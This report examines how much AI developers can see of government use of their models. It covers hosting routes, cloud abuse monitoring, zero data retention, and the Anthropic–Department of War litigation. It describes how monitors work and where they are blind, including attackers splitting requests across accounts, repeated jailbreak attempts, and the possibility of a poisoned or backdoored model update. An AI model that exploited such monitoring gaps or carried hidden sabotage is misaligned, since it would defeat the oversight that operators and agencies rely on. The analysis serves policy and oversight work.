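# What AI developers can see of government use of their models, and how contracts could restore reporting

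## Who stands between an AI developer and a government user?

Government agencies use large language models for work that ranges from drafting letters to analysing foreign intelligence. A large language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that takes a request in ordinary language (the prompt) and returns text or carries out a task (the output). The company that trained the model, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, is its developer. Agencies often reach the model through other companies. A cloud host, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) or Microsoft Azure, runs the model on its computers. An integrator, such as Palantir, builds the model into a product for the agency's particular work. A reseller may also sell the agency access to the model. According to Anthropic's *Claude for government*, agencies can buy Anthropic's model Claude through the distributor Carahsoft or directly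 from Anthropic.

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The court issued the order in a lawsuit between Anthropic and the Department of War (the executive branch's name for the Department of Defense since September 2025). Since March 2025 the department has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. For example, Albergotti (2026) reports in *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* that officials monitoring the January 2026 seizure of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, had Claude on their screens through Amazon's Top Secret cloud and Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP).

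Laws and contracts can make a developer answerable for what its model does in use. How much the developer knows about that use depends first on where the model runs, and there are four main routes:

- On the developer's own service, the agency deals with the developer directly, as when OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 to agencies through ChatGPT Enterprise in August 2026, which Kelley (2026) reported in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*.
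- On a commercial cloud, a host runs a copy of the model in the same service that it sells to private firms.
- A government cloud region, such as AWS GovCloud, is a separate part of a host's cloud with security approval for sensitive but unclassified government data.
- A classified air-gapped network has no connection to the public internet, and the model runs entirely inside it.

Anthropic sells its own product, Claude for Government, but it runs on a partner's infrastructure, according to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude for Government*, and its federal security authorisation is held through Palantir's cloud service. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Public Sector FAQs* listed only AWS as a route for data at the Secret level and above. Anthropic has since begun a classified pilot of Claude for Government.

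### The route of one prompt

Suppose an analyst at a federal agency wants a summary of a month's reports about a port. The agency uses Palantir's AIP, which sends the request to Claude on Bedrock, the AWS service that runs other companies' models. This section relies mostly on the companies' own descriptions of their standard arrangements, and a particular contract may differ.

The analyst types the request into the integrator's application. The application can add instructions and passages from the agency's files, so the prompt that reaches the model may be much longer than what the analyst wrote. The platform also writes an audit log. According to Palantir's *Audit logs*, each entry shows who acted, what they did, when, and on which resource. Entries are ready within about 15 minutes, and Palantir advises customers to load them into their own security monitoring system. Palantir's *AIP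 architecture* also lists monitoring tools for every step of an AI workflow. The agency can therefore hold a detailed record, on a platform that the integrator built. Even a complete file of prompts would cover only part of what such an application does, because the language model usually makes up 10% to 20% of a customised application, according to Albergotti, who drew on conversations with people at Palantir.

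The request then goes to the cloud host. According to *Data protection*, a page of AWS's Bedrock manual, when a developer delivers a model, AWS copies it and the software that runs it into an account that the Bedrock team owns. The developer cannot enter that account, so it cannot access the logs, prompts or outputs. Microsoft likewise says its Azure AI services have no runtime connection to the companies that supply the models.

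The host counts usage for billing and may also monitor for abuse by running automated checks of prompts and outputs for forbidden use. Whether it keeps the text depends on the model and the customer's settings. For Anthropic's newest generally available models, AWS's *Data retention* allows AWS to store the text for up to 30 days and its staff to review it, but nothing is passed to Anthropic. On Azure, Microsoft may select a sample of a customer's prompts and outputs when its systems detect signs of abuse. Automated tools review the sample first, and authorised Microsoft employees read it if necessary.

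The model does not store the prompts it processes, so any record at this stage comes from the software around it. Claude Gov, for example, runs with a monitoring safeguard that records a risk score for each prompt, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic has no access to those scores.

The output travels back through the host and the application to the analyst's screen. Palantir promises in *AIP security and privacy* that outside model services discard the text after answering and that the services' staff cannot read it. This seems to conflict with the 30-day storage that AWS requires for the newest Claude models, unless Palantir's customers use other models or have an exemption. If the analyst's next step, such as exporting a file or recommending a search, leaves any record, that record is in the integrator's audit log and the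 agency's own files.

No step in this route sends a record to Anthropic, but people at the companies may still talk. Albergotti reported that Palantir holds regular check-ins with Anthropic. The companies' conversation about the Maduro operation is in dispute, but Anthropic confirmed that it has routine technical discussions with its partners.

### Content, metadata, scores and control

"Access" can mean four different things, and a developer may have one without the others.

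Content, meaning the text of prompts and outputs, is the most informative kind of information about use and the kind governments guard most closely. Before the lawsuit, unnamed sources in Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* disagreed about whether Anthropic could see enough of the Pentagon's use to be confident about it. The court record has since settled the narrower point that Anthropic cannot view the department's prompts or directly see how the department uses its model.

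Metadata is information about the traffic, such as the number of requests, their times and the accounts that sent them. Whoever bills for the service must collect at least some of it. When an agency uses Claude through AWS or Google, that is typically the cloud provider, which charges by the quantity of text processed. A sudden rise in volume at three in the morning might be worth asking about, but the metadata would not show what anyone had asked the model.

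Classifier scores lie between the two. A classifier is a smaller model that rates prompts or outputs for signs of a forbidden use, such as incitement to violence. It can produce a score without any person reading the text, and a host can share the score without sharing the text. The April 2026 version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* allowed AWS to share anonymised classifier metrics with developers, but not prompts or outputs. A later version omits the sentence that allowed this. With Claude Gov, the scores exist but the developer cannot read them.

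Control is the power to change the model, block a request or shut the service down. On the commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's safeguards can detect activity the company considers harmful as it happens, and can sometimes intervene. The safeguard on Claude Gov cannot intervene. According to evidence that the government did not rebut, Anthropic also cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is deployed on the department's systems. A developer can have control without stored content. Anthropic permits zero data retention for some customers, which means nobody stores prompts and outputs after the model has answered, but its real-time classifiers still apply to all their traffic.

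### What each duty presupposes

A safety condition is a term in a law or contract that requires a developer to detect misuse, report incidents or deliver safety fixes. The developer needs some knowledge to meet each of these duties, but not always the same knowledge.

To detect misuse, a developer needs content, scores, or at least some pattern in the metadata, and a single request often provides too little. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which sets the rules for its most capable models, justifies a minimum of 30 days' storage by saying that some misuse becomes detectable only across many requests. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that the company needs to correlate data across time and accounts. Anthropic was defending a rule that many of its customers found difficult, but the argument is sound on its own terms, because a person who wants help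 breaking into a computer network can divide the job into a dozen ordinary-looking questions and spread them over several accounts.

A developer can report an incident only if it knows the incident happened, and prompts and outputs may not show that. If an official acts on a mistaken summary, the damage occurs in an office or in the field, while the exchange with the model looks like any other. A developer that can't read any prompts or outputs may still learn of an incident if the agency or the integrator tells it.

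To fix a problem with a model, a developer has to know about it and have a way to deliver the fix. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the general commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Once Anthropic learned of the problem, it worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission, according to evidence cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. That was an easy case because a refusal is obvious to the person who receives it and the partners were able to help. A subtly wrong answer might prompt no complaint. Fixes are also harder to deliver on the Department of War's systems, where Anthropic cannot patch a deployed model the way a company patches ordinary software. It has to train a replacement, which the cloud providers and the department then test before the department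 uses it.

If a developer owes a duty but lacks the knowledge or access to perform it, it might be in breach without having had any means of complying. Alternatively, the duty might cover only what the developer happens to know, which could be very little. A law or contract could instead place the duty on the host, the integrator or the agency, which have the records, or could require them to tell the developer enough for it to act. The best arrangement for detecting problems may differ from the best one for fixing them.

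### Misuse by the agency, misuse by an individual, and faults in the model

Whether the developer learns of a harm also depends on who or what is causing it, because that determines whether the people who hold the records want the developer to know.

An agency misuses a model when its officials, acting with its authority, use the model in a way that breaks the law or the developer's usage policy, which is a contractual list of forbidden uses. Anthropic's usage policy for the Department of War always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it. When an agency misuses a model, it has the best evidence of the misuse and the least reason to share it. The cloud host's procedures may not help much either, because if the agency holds the account, the host's questions go to the agency itself. Under AWS's current *Amazon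 Bedrock abuse detection* rules, when automated checks find a possible violation, AWS may send questions to the e-mail address on the customer's account, and it can suspend a customer that does not reply or comply.

When a rogue employee or an intruder uses an agency's access against its wishes, the agency has a strong incentive to detect the misuse, and ordinary security tools are designed for that purpose. Palantir suggests that customers watch for failed logins, unusual login times and large exports outside business hours. The agency might well catch the person without the developer's help. But it cannot easily compare the activity with similar activity in other organisations' accounts, which a host or developer with many customers might be able to do.

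Harmful behaviour that nobody intended comes from the model itself. Language models can produce responses that diverge from their trainers' goals, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the risk is greater when a model acts as an agent, carrying out tasks with little or no human supervision. One person familiar with the Pentagon's negotiations told Axios that the companies do not fully understand how their models will respond in certain scenarios, or why. The agency will usually want such a fault repaired but may not recognise it, and its logs may be less useful than they are against a human culprit. Service accounts belong to programs instead of people. Palantir does not typically attribute actions taken solely by these accounts to any organisation, and it leaves unattributed actions out of the log that an organisation exports. Some applications that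 an organisation registers for its own use are an exception. Otherwise, an AI agent running under a service account could do something harmful that never appears in the agency's exported log.

The same output can have different causes. Suppose an agency's system has gathered far more information about US citizens than a case required. Officials may have ordered it, an employee may have been looking up a neighbour, or the model may have collected more than its user intended, a risk that Anthropic raised with the Department of War. To tell these apart, an investigator would need the instructions, the user's identity and the record of what happened afterwards, none of which the developer has in the chain described above.

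## Who can read the prompts when a government buys a model through a commercial cloud?

When a government agency buys a model through a commercial cloud, the cloud host's staff can read the agency's prompts in some circumstances, but the developer's staff usually cannot. How much the host can read depends on the model, the part of the cloud the agency uses, and any exemption the agency has obtained. The companies changed several of these rules during 2026, mostly because of their newest models.

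### How Microsoft checks for abuse on Azure

Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own computers and does not make prompts or outputs available to OpenAI. It looks for abuse itself, in a process that Microsoft describes roughly as follows:

1. Classifiers check prompts and outputs for harmful content and rate its severity.
2. Other software looks for patterns in the customer's use. The score rises with the amount and severity of harmful content, and with signs of intent such as repeated jailbreak attempts, which are attempts to make the model ignore its safety rules.
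3. When either check raises a flag, Microsoft may select a sample of the customer's prompts and outputs. By default, another AI model reviews the sample without storing it.
4. If the AI reviewer is not confident enough, or is unavailable, authorised Microsoft employees may read the text.
5. If Microsoft confirms the abuse, it e-mails the customer, who can usually explain or fix the problem. Microsoft may suspend or end the customer's access if the abuse is severe, keeps happening or goes unaddressed.

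A separate filter works while the model is answering and can block harmful text immediately.

To allow human review, Microsoft stores text in the same geographical area as the customer's service and separately from other customers' text. Reviewers can open only requests that the system has flagged or that form part of a suspicious pattern, and a team manager must approve their access. Microsoft does not state how long it keeps this text, or whether it stores every prompt or only the flagged ones.

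OpenAI has no role in any of these steps. Microsoft does not say whether it would tell OpenAI that a customer had misused an OpenAI model, or that Microsoft had suspended the customer. The gap is odder for xAI's model Grok, because Microsoft's terms for Grok on Azure give xAI the right to enforce its own usage policy. If Microsoft withholds Grok prompts from xAI, as it withholds prompts from OpenAI, xAI could use that right only after someone else told it about a violation.

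### What modified abuse monitoring switches off

Some customers do not want Microsoft's staff to read their text, or have no right to allow it. Microsoft offers them modified abuse monitoring, which exempts their text from storage and human review. Applicants must have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme, and must meet further requirements. A large federal agency would probably already have an account team.

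Once Microsoft approves the exemption, it stops storing prompts and outputs for abuse review, and its staff stop reading them. The customer can check that storage is off in its account settings, which show a "ContentLogging" property, set to "false", only when that is the case.

AI models may still review prompts and outputs as they pass through, and the real-time filter stays on unless the customer gets separate approval to turn it off. If the automated review finds signs of severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft can limit the customer's access. It may also ask the customer to accept human review again, to reduce the risk of further limits. An exempt agency could therefore get an email from Microsoft about suspected misuse even if nobody at Microsoft had read its prompts or outputs.

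Microsoft warns that detection may be "less accurate" under the exemption, but gives no figures. Accuracy would probably fall because the exemption removes the people who, in the standard process, review cases that the AI reviewer could not decide. Without them, Microsoft has to act on the automated evidence alone or take no action. It could wrongly flag a public health laboratory that asks about anthrax, or miss a careful attacker whose prompts look like the laboratory's.

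### The government region of Azure

An agency may not need the exemption, because some abuse monitoring features are off from the start in Azure Government, Microsoft's separate cloud for US government work. Microsoft instead makes customers responsible for taking reasonable measures to detect and stop use that violates Microsoft's terms. Automated classification and filtering remain on by default, and customers that need different filters can apply for them.

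Microsoft does not list the missing features, but it said in its July 2025 guide to the region that none of the Azure OpenAI features then available there stored customer data after processing. If so, a human reviewer would have had nothing to read. That may have changed, because Microsoft's 2026 guidance specifies where stored data must remain.

An agency using Microsoft's commercial cloud has to ask the company to stop reviewing its prompts. In the government region, Microsoft reviews less by default and the agency does part of the review itself, even when its own leadership ordered the use being reviewed.

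### Amazon Bedrock and zero operator access

AWS builds more of the separation into the system. It keeps each developer's models in a separate account in every region where it offers Bedrock, and developers cannot access these accounts.

An engineer who logs in to repair an ordinary server might be able to see customer data. Zero operator access is a hosting design that prevents staff of both the host and the developer from seeing data this way. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* states that Anthropic's staff have no access to the infrastructure that runs Claude on Bedrock.

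AWS promises the same for its GovCloud regions, which US citizens operate from US soil. AWS says no operator at AWS or at the developer can access prompts, outputs or the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds) while a model is processing a request there. OpenAI's GPT models are available on these terms too. According to AWS's *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), they are approved in GovCloud for sensitive work at FedRAMP High, the top tier of the federal programme for approving cloud services, and at the Defense Department's Impact Levels 4 and 5.

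AWS supports the promise with attestation, which is cryptographic proof that a particular piece of software is running on a particular machine. A component called NitroTPM supplies the proof, which should no longer match if someone replaced the approved software with a version that copied prompts. This is stronger than a written policy, at least for those who can check the proof. AWS does not say in its GovCloud announcement whether an agency or a developer can check it for Bedrock or must rely on AWS's checks.

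The promise also covers only the time when the model is processing a request, so it does not rule out someone reading text that AWS stores afterwards. AWS's general rules for Bedrock make exceptions to zero operator access for abuse detection on particular models and for checks for child sexual abuse material. If AWS detects apparent abuse material in an image, it may store and review the image and report it to the authorities. The GovCloud announcement mentions neither exception, and AWS does not make clear whether they apply there.

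A customer can keep its own record of prompts and outputs with Bedrock's logging service, but it has to switch the service on. Anthropic's *Claude on Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-runtime)* recommends that customers keep at least 30 days of activity logs to investigate any potential misuse. The agency decides whether to keep this record and who may read it.

### Zero data retention on the developers' own services

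A developer may not see everything even when an agency deals with it directly. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer zero data retention to approved customers who connect their own software to the companies' models.

By default, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days. The logs can contain prompts, responses, and metadata such as classifier results. OpenAI offers two exemptions, Zero Data Retention and Modified Abuse Monitoring. Under both, OpenAI promises to exclude only the customer's content from the logs, so it can presumably still keep the classifier results. Zero Data Retention also overrides any instruction in the customer's software to store a response. Customers with either exemption become responsible for making sure that their users follow OpenAI's policies.

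Anthropic's version has a large exception. If its automated systems flag a chat or session, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years, even for a customer with zero data retention, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*. OpenAI's standing exception is much narrower, covering images that may show child sexual abuse, so OpenAI would normally have no copy of a flagged prompt. However, if reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent activity that poses a severe risk, OpenAI can notify a particular customer in writing that certain models no longer qualify for the exemption. It may then keep and read the text that its classifiers flag.

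Some features cannot work without storage. Anthropic's batch service, for example, processes large sets of requests together and keeps them for 29 days. Anthropic does not block customers with zero data retention agreements from using it, so an agency with such an agreement could still leave text with Anthropic if one of its programmers used the batch service.

Anthropic's terms also apply to some Claude products sold through commercial clouds. AWS sells Claude through Bedrock, where AWS is the data processor (the company that handles data on the customer's behalf), and through Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic is the data processor. Google likewise offers one version of Claude that Google manages and another that Anthropic manages. Anthropic is also the data processor for Claude in Microsoft Foundry, Azure's service for AI models, although Microsoft alone handles the data for OpenAI's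 models on that service. Two agencies that both say they "use Claude on AWS" could therefore have given their prompts to different companies.

### Google as host and developer

Google developed the Gemini models and runs the cloud that sells them, so the developer can read whatever the host's staff can read. Google may log prompts to detect abuse. According to Google Cloud, authorised employees may assess the prompts that its systems flag and ask the customer to explain them. Google may suspend a customer that does not address the problem.

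This logging applies only to customers on Google Cloud's standard terms of service. Customers with a separate Google Cloud Master Agreement are exempt by default, and others can apply for an exemption. A large agency might therefore be exempt without having asked. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* explains that abuse logging is only one reason Google stores data, and that customers must take action in several areas to achieve zero retention.

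### Stricter storage for the most capable models

Microsoft says it may apply stricter criteria for turning off abuse monitoring on some advanced models, but it does not name the models. Anthropic and AWS are more specific.

In April 2026, AWS described abuse detection on Bedrock as fully automated, with no human review and no storage of prompts or outputs. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 and began to require that their prompts and outputs be stored for 30 days on every platform. This rule also covers the models Anthropic released in August and November, including Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one will work. On its own platform, Anthropic lets a small group of approved reviewers read flagged text, and a log they cannot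 alter records each time they do so.

At first, customers who wanted Fable 5 on Bedrock had to accept a setting that let AWS share their data with the model's developer, Anthropic. Securosis, a security research firm, objected that many customers had chosen Bedrock to keep their data away from the developer. It also found that AWS said the data would leave its security boundary, while Anthropic said the stored data would stay in AWS. Securosis suggested that both could be true if Anthropic's reviewers read the text inside AWS's storage. It also worried that anyone with the right key could change the setting for a whole account before the security team heard of it.

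By October, AWS had replaced this arrangement. It now stores all Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 traffic itself, and its own staff do any review. The old setting still exists, but choosing it does not make AWS share anything with a developer. For OpenAI's GPT models, except those with public weights, AWS stores only flagged traffic, for up to 30 days, and analyses it automatically.

After these changes, Anthropic requires human review for access to its best models, but on Bedrock AWS does the reviewing and does not say whether it reports what it finds. For a time in 2026, AWS's terms allowed it to share prompts with Anthropic, and AWS's customers had reason to object. This suggests that the technical limits of cloud hosting are not the only reason developers lack access to prompts.

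If an agency cannot accept storage, its administrators can forbid it across the whole organisation. Bedrock then blocks requests to the Fable models but still accepts requests to older ones such as Claude Opus 4.8. Eligible customers can also use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on Bedrock with zero data retention until 31 December 2026. Anthropic decides which customers qualify for zero data retention on Claude models, even when AWS runs them. It also allows certain products built on Claude to pass the exemption on to their eligible customers. This could explain how Palantir can promise that outside model services discard the text after answering, although Anthropic does not name the products.

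The exemption is meant as an interim step toward Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system Anthropic announced in September 2026 that lets customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts and sends them the flags directly. OpenAI, by contrast, said in August that it would keep offering zero retention for its most advanced models, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated systems that look for patterns across related requests, with OpenAI receiving only the category and severity of an alert. OpenAI has also reserved the right to require some customers to let it store their text in encrypted form, which its staff would read only if the law required it.

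Google has separate terms for what it calls Advanced AI. Customers consent to these terms in a safety addendum, and Google Cloud explains how a customer's administrators can prevent individual users from consenting.

### Inspecting a prompt without storing it

A company can promise not to store prompts and still inspect them. Software can scan a prompt in memory, produce a score and then discard the text. Microsoft may do this under modified abuse monitoring, and Anthropic does it for customers with zero data retention. Zero operator access is a separate promise that restricts access by people but still allows automated checks. A Bedrock customer can set storage to "none", but AWS still reserves a general right to use automated abuse detection.

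The right contract depends on what the agency is worried about. If it fears that an outsider could read or steal its text, a scan that leaves no copy may be acceptable. If it objects to any outside analysis of what its officials ask, it would need to have the classifiers turned off as well, or run them itself.

The distinction also affects how much anyone can find out later. A scan can stop a dangerous request as it happens, but once the text is gone, nobody at the host or the developer can check whether the classifier was right or search earlier traffic for a newly discovered method of attack. A host that discards the text but keeps the classifier's scores could see that one account had triggered the same classifier forty times in a week, but it couldn't tell whether the cause was an attacker or an office that handles unpleasant material.

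### The routes compared

The table shows the standard terms for each route in late 2026. A flag is an automated finding of possible misuse.

| Route | Who stores prompts and outputs | Who runs classifiers | Who hears of a flag | Who can suspend use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models on Azure | Microsoft, for human review | Microsoft | Microsoft, then the customer if Microsoft confirms abuse | Microsoft |
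| OpenAI models on Azure with modified abuse monitoring | Nobody, for abuse review | Microsoft | Microsoft, then the customer | Microsoft |
| OpenAI models in Azure Government | Nobody in July 2025; now unclear | Microsoft, by default | Unclear; the agency must detect misuse itself | Presumably Microsoft |
| Bedrock, models that allow zero retention | Nobody, unless the customer turns on logging | AWS may | AWS, which may question the customer | AWS |
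| Bedrock, OpenAI's GPT models | AWS, flagged traffic for up to 30 days | AWS | AWS, which may question the customer | AWS |
| Bedrock, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | AWS, all traffic for up to 30 days | AWS | AWS, which may question the customer | AWS |
| Bedrock in GovCloud | Unclear whether the 30-day rules apply | Unclear, apart from filters that the customer sets | Unclear | Presumably AWS |
| Gemini on Google Cloud, standard terms | Google may log prompts | Google | Google, which may question the customer | Google |
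| OpenAI's own service with zero data retention | Nobody, except for suspected child abuse images | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's own service with zero data retention | Anthropic, flagged text for up to two years | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |

The rows for Azure and Bedrock list nothing that OpenAI or Anthropic receives. Customers pay the hosts to keep prompts from the developers, but there is less obvious reason for a host to withhold the fact that it suspended a customer for misusing a developer's model, which it could report without revealing any text. Neither Microsoft nor AWS publicly commits to telling developers about such suspensions, although their private contracts with developers may require it.

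If an integrator holds the cloud account, AWS sends its questions about suspected misuse to the integrator, so the agency may not hear about them either. Whether it does could depend on its contract with the integrator.

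## What can a developer see once its model runs on a classified network?

On the Department of War's classified systems, Anthropic cannot see what officials ask Claude or how they use it. Classified contracts are rarely public, so the best evidence comes from litigation in which both sides had to tell judges what Anthropic could see and do after delivering a model.

The litigation grew out of a contract negotiation. In autumn 2025 the Department told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 3 March 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. The label is meant for suppliers that might sabotage government systems or spy through them. Anthropic challenged the two designations in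 separate courts. A federal district court in California set one aside, and the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit (the D.C. Circuit) upheld the other.

### What Anthropic cannot see or do

In its order of 27 August 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described three layers of protection that the commercial version of Claude has. Claude Gov has some of them, but in a weaker form.

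| Layer | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov on the Department's systems |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions | Anthropic also trains the model to handle classified material that commercial Claude may refuse |
| Monitoring | Safeguards detect harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene | A safeguard records risk scores that Anthropic cannot read, and it cannot intervene |
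| Usage policy | The standard list of forbidden uses | A shorter list, which Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing |

The court did not say who, if anyone, reads the risk scores. If the Department's security staff review them, they might catch an analyst misusing the system; otherwise the scores are only stored in a log. Because Anthropic does not see the scores or the prompts behind them, it cannot tell whether its safeguard is missing dangerous requests or routinely flagging ordinary intelligence work.

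The companies that agreed to the usage policy were the Department's platform partners. By January 2026 the policy allowed offensive cyber operations, some intelligence collection, and the analysis of foreign intelligence. Anthropic would therefore have to distinguish forbidden surveillance from permitted intelligence work that might look much the same, without seeing either.

Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the D.C. Circuit on 22 April, quotes more detailed sworn statements. After deployment, Anthropic cannot "operate or access any classifiers, probes, or other runtime monitoring systems". (Probes check a model's internal activity for warning signs.) Its staff cannot log in to a Department system to change or disable a running model, and there is "no back door or remote kill switch". A deployed model does not change by itself, and Anthropic cannot push changes to it without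 the Department's approval. In practice, the company can influence how Claude behaves for the Department only before deployment.

The brief also mentions a possible exception. The Department can give Anthropic engineers with security clearances access to a deployed model, although Anthropic maintained that they would work only on the Department's instructions and under its oversight. These engineers might well see how officials use Claude, but secrecy rules would presumably stop them from telling colleagues without clearance, including most of the Anthropic staff who study misuse.

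### How good is the evidence?

The California court treated these limits on access as undisputed. It decided the case by summary judgment, which lets a judge rule without a trial when the evidence leaves no genuine dispute about the facts that matter. Anthropic submitted declarations from its chief science officer and from Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector. The government offered no evidence that Anthropic could reach a deployed model, so the judge could accept the declarations without anyone inspecting the systems.

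Anthropic had a motive to emphasise how little it could see and do, because this was its best answer to the charge that it might sabotage military systems. But the Department was well placed to contradict the company, and evidence of a single remote login would have greatly helped its case. The Department had begun auditing Anthropic's existing technology for malicious or unintended intrusions, but did not claim to have found any wrongdoing. Its lawyers also relied on Ramasamy's account of how the Department tests new models. The declarations therefore deserve more trust than a company's description of itself usually does.

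The government contested this for a while. According to Anthropic, the Department submitted a declaration in the D.C. Circuit case that claimed to identify ways the company could affect its models before and after delivery. But by the time of the California ruling, government lawyers were arguing that real-time access to deployed models was not the Department's "true concern". The California court took this as a concession that the fear of interference during an operation had been unfounded.

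The evidence covers one company's arrangements with one department, and other developers may have negotiated different terms. OpenAI's agreement with the Department reportedly includes a "safety layer", which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dismissed in an internal memo as "safety theater". Anthropic's classified pilot of its own product, Claude for Government, may also work differently. The California court made no finding about what Palantir's or AWS's staff can see on the classified systems. The arrangements may not last, since by April the Department had cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and begun to remove Claude, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026).

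### The question about Venezuela

A developer that cannot read the logs can still ask someone who might know how its model was used. Press reports say that after the Maduro operation in January 2026, someone at Anthropic asked Palantir about Claude's role in it. The government's side heard disapproval in the question, while Anthropic described its conversations with partners as routine and technical.

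The court papers contain fewer details than the press reports. Emil Michael, the under secretary of war who led the negotiations with Anthropic, stated in a declaration that an Anthropic executive had questioned whether it was proper to use Claude during an operation. The executive made the comment to a company that supplies the Department with operational software. The California court's order does not name Venezuela or Palantir, but the description fits the press reports.

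The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California could not tell from the government's record whether the executive's comment was about Claude's reliability at the task, the legality or morality of the use, or something else. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use. Amodei had told the Department that Anthropic had no objection before the Department took any action against the company.

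Anthropic had no monitoring data from the Department's systems, so it had to ask a person, whether the executive only wanted to know if Claude had worked properly or suspected a breach of the usage policy. On its own commercial service, Anthropic could have started with its monitoring data.

In a memorandum recommending action against Anthropic, Michael wrote that the company's leaders had questioned a use their contract clearly permitted, during active military operations, and that this made a hostile posture worse. The Department had some reason to be uneasy, because officers who depend on a tool do not want to learn that its supplier may doubt the mission. The answer to the supplier's question may also be classified. Anthropic holds a Top Secret facility clearance, but that does not entitle it to the details of every operation.

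The California court held that a technology vendor does not become a potential adversary by asking probing questions. But in April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation it was reviewing, partly because of a recent disagreement between Anthropic and the Department about military uses of Claude, apparently the same episode. Given both decisions, a cautious lawyer would probably tell a developer not to ask about a particular operation unless its contract gave it the right to do so.

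### The Department's case

Michael's four-page memorandum, dated 2 March, contains the government's whole rationale for the designation that the California court reviewed. He argued that AI models are easy to manipulate and that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if it thought someone had crossed one of its red lines. The Department would then be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden biases or back doors. He also warned that Claude could degrade as Anthropic introduced new data.

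His central argument was that Anthropic, by insisting on terms stricter than the law, was trying to give itself an "operational veto" over the military. The phrase covers several powers, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

Anthropic did want a contractual veto, in that its terms would have forbidden two kinds of use even where the law allowed them. If the Department went ahead anyway, Anthropic would first have to find out. Its remedy would then be a claim for breach of contract, probably against the partner that had agreed to the policy.

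Michael also accused Anthropic of seeking an approval role in operational decisions. He later explained that he meant a meeting on 4 December 2025, at which Anthropic's leaders said the Department would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to a red line. Anthropic denied ever asking for an approval role and proposed contract language disclaiming any operational veto. If Michael's account is accurate, the calls would have been one of the few ways for Anthropic to learn about a sensitive use before it happened. The Department understandably disliked the idea, since an officer with minutes to decide would have had to call the company and perhaps describe a secret operation.

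No evidence supported the claim that Anthropic had a technical veto, meaning a power to switch Claude off or alter it remotely. In a declaration on 17 March, Michael said it was reasonably likely that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off the Department's use of Claude before or during an operation. In a second declaration a week later, he dropped this claim and discussed only the risk from model updates.

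The government's main argument became the risk of what its lawyers called "model poisoning". Anthropic trains each version of Claude, so if it wanted to influence military operations, it could build that influence into a new version before handing it over. This requires no access to the Department's systems, so the declarations about access do not address it. The Department's main protection is to test each new version before using it.

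Anthropic replied that a real saboteur would have quietly accepted the Department's terms and stayed in the supply chain. It also pointed out that signing the contract would not have removed the danger, since a company willing to poison a model could do so under any terms. Yet the government had told the California court in March that it would not have acted if Anthropic had accepted the "all lawful uses" clause. This seriously weakens the sabotage theory, because it suggests that the dispute was about the terms.

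The Department's supporters have a better argument that does not depend on sabotage. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the California court gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. A supplier can create that uncertainty openly, for example by announcing a new restriction before it delivers the next version. But that uncertainty is a reason to choose a different supplier, which Anthropic agreed the Department was free to do.

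### The California ruling

The designation in the California case was based on Section 3252 of the military procurement code, which defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California read this as covering covert acts and hacking. Anthropic had stated its position openly during a contract negotiation, and the court found no basis for inferring that it would commit sabotage.

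Anthropic's lack of access also mattered to its constitutional claim that it should have had a hearing before the designation. The court found that the Department had misunderstood how Claude works once deployed, and that Anthropic could easily have corrected this if it had received notice and a chance to reply. The company learned the factual basis for the designation only after suing.

The court also rejected the argument about new versions. The Department tests each Claude model with prompts that resemble its real work, and it decides when to deploy a new one. The government produced no evidence that this testing would miss a vulnerability planted by Anthropic. The court observed that many defence technology suppliers could try to slip something harmful into an update, and the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other opaque AI model. Anthropic differed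 from other suppliers in that it had asked questions and criticised the Department in public.

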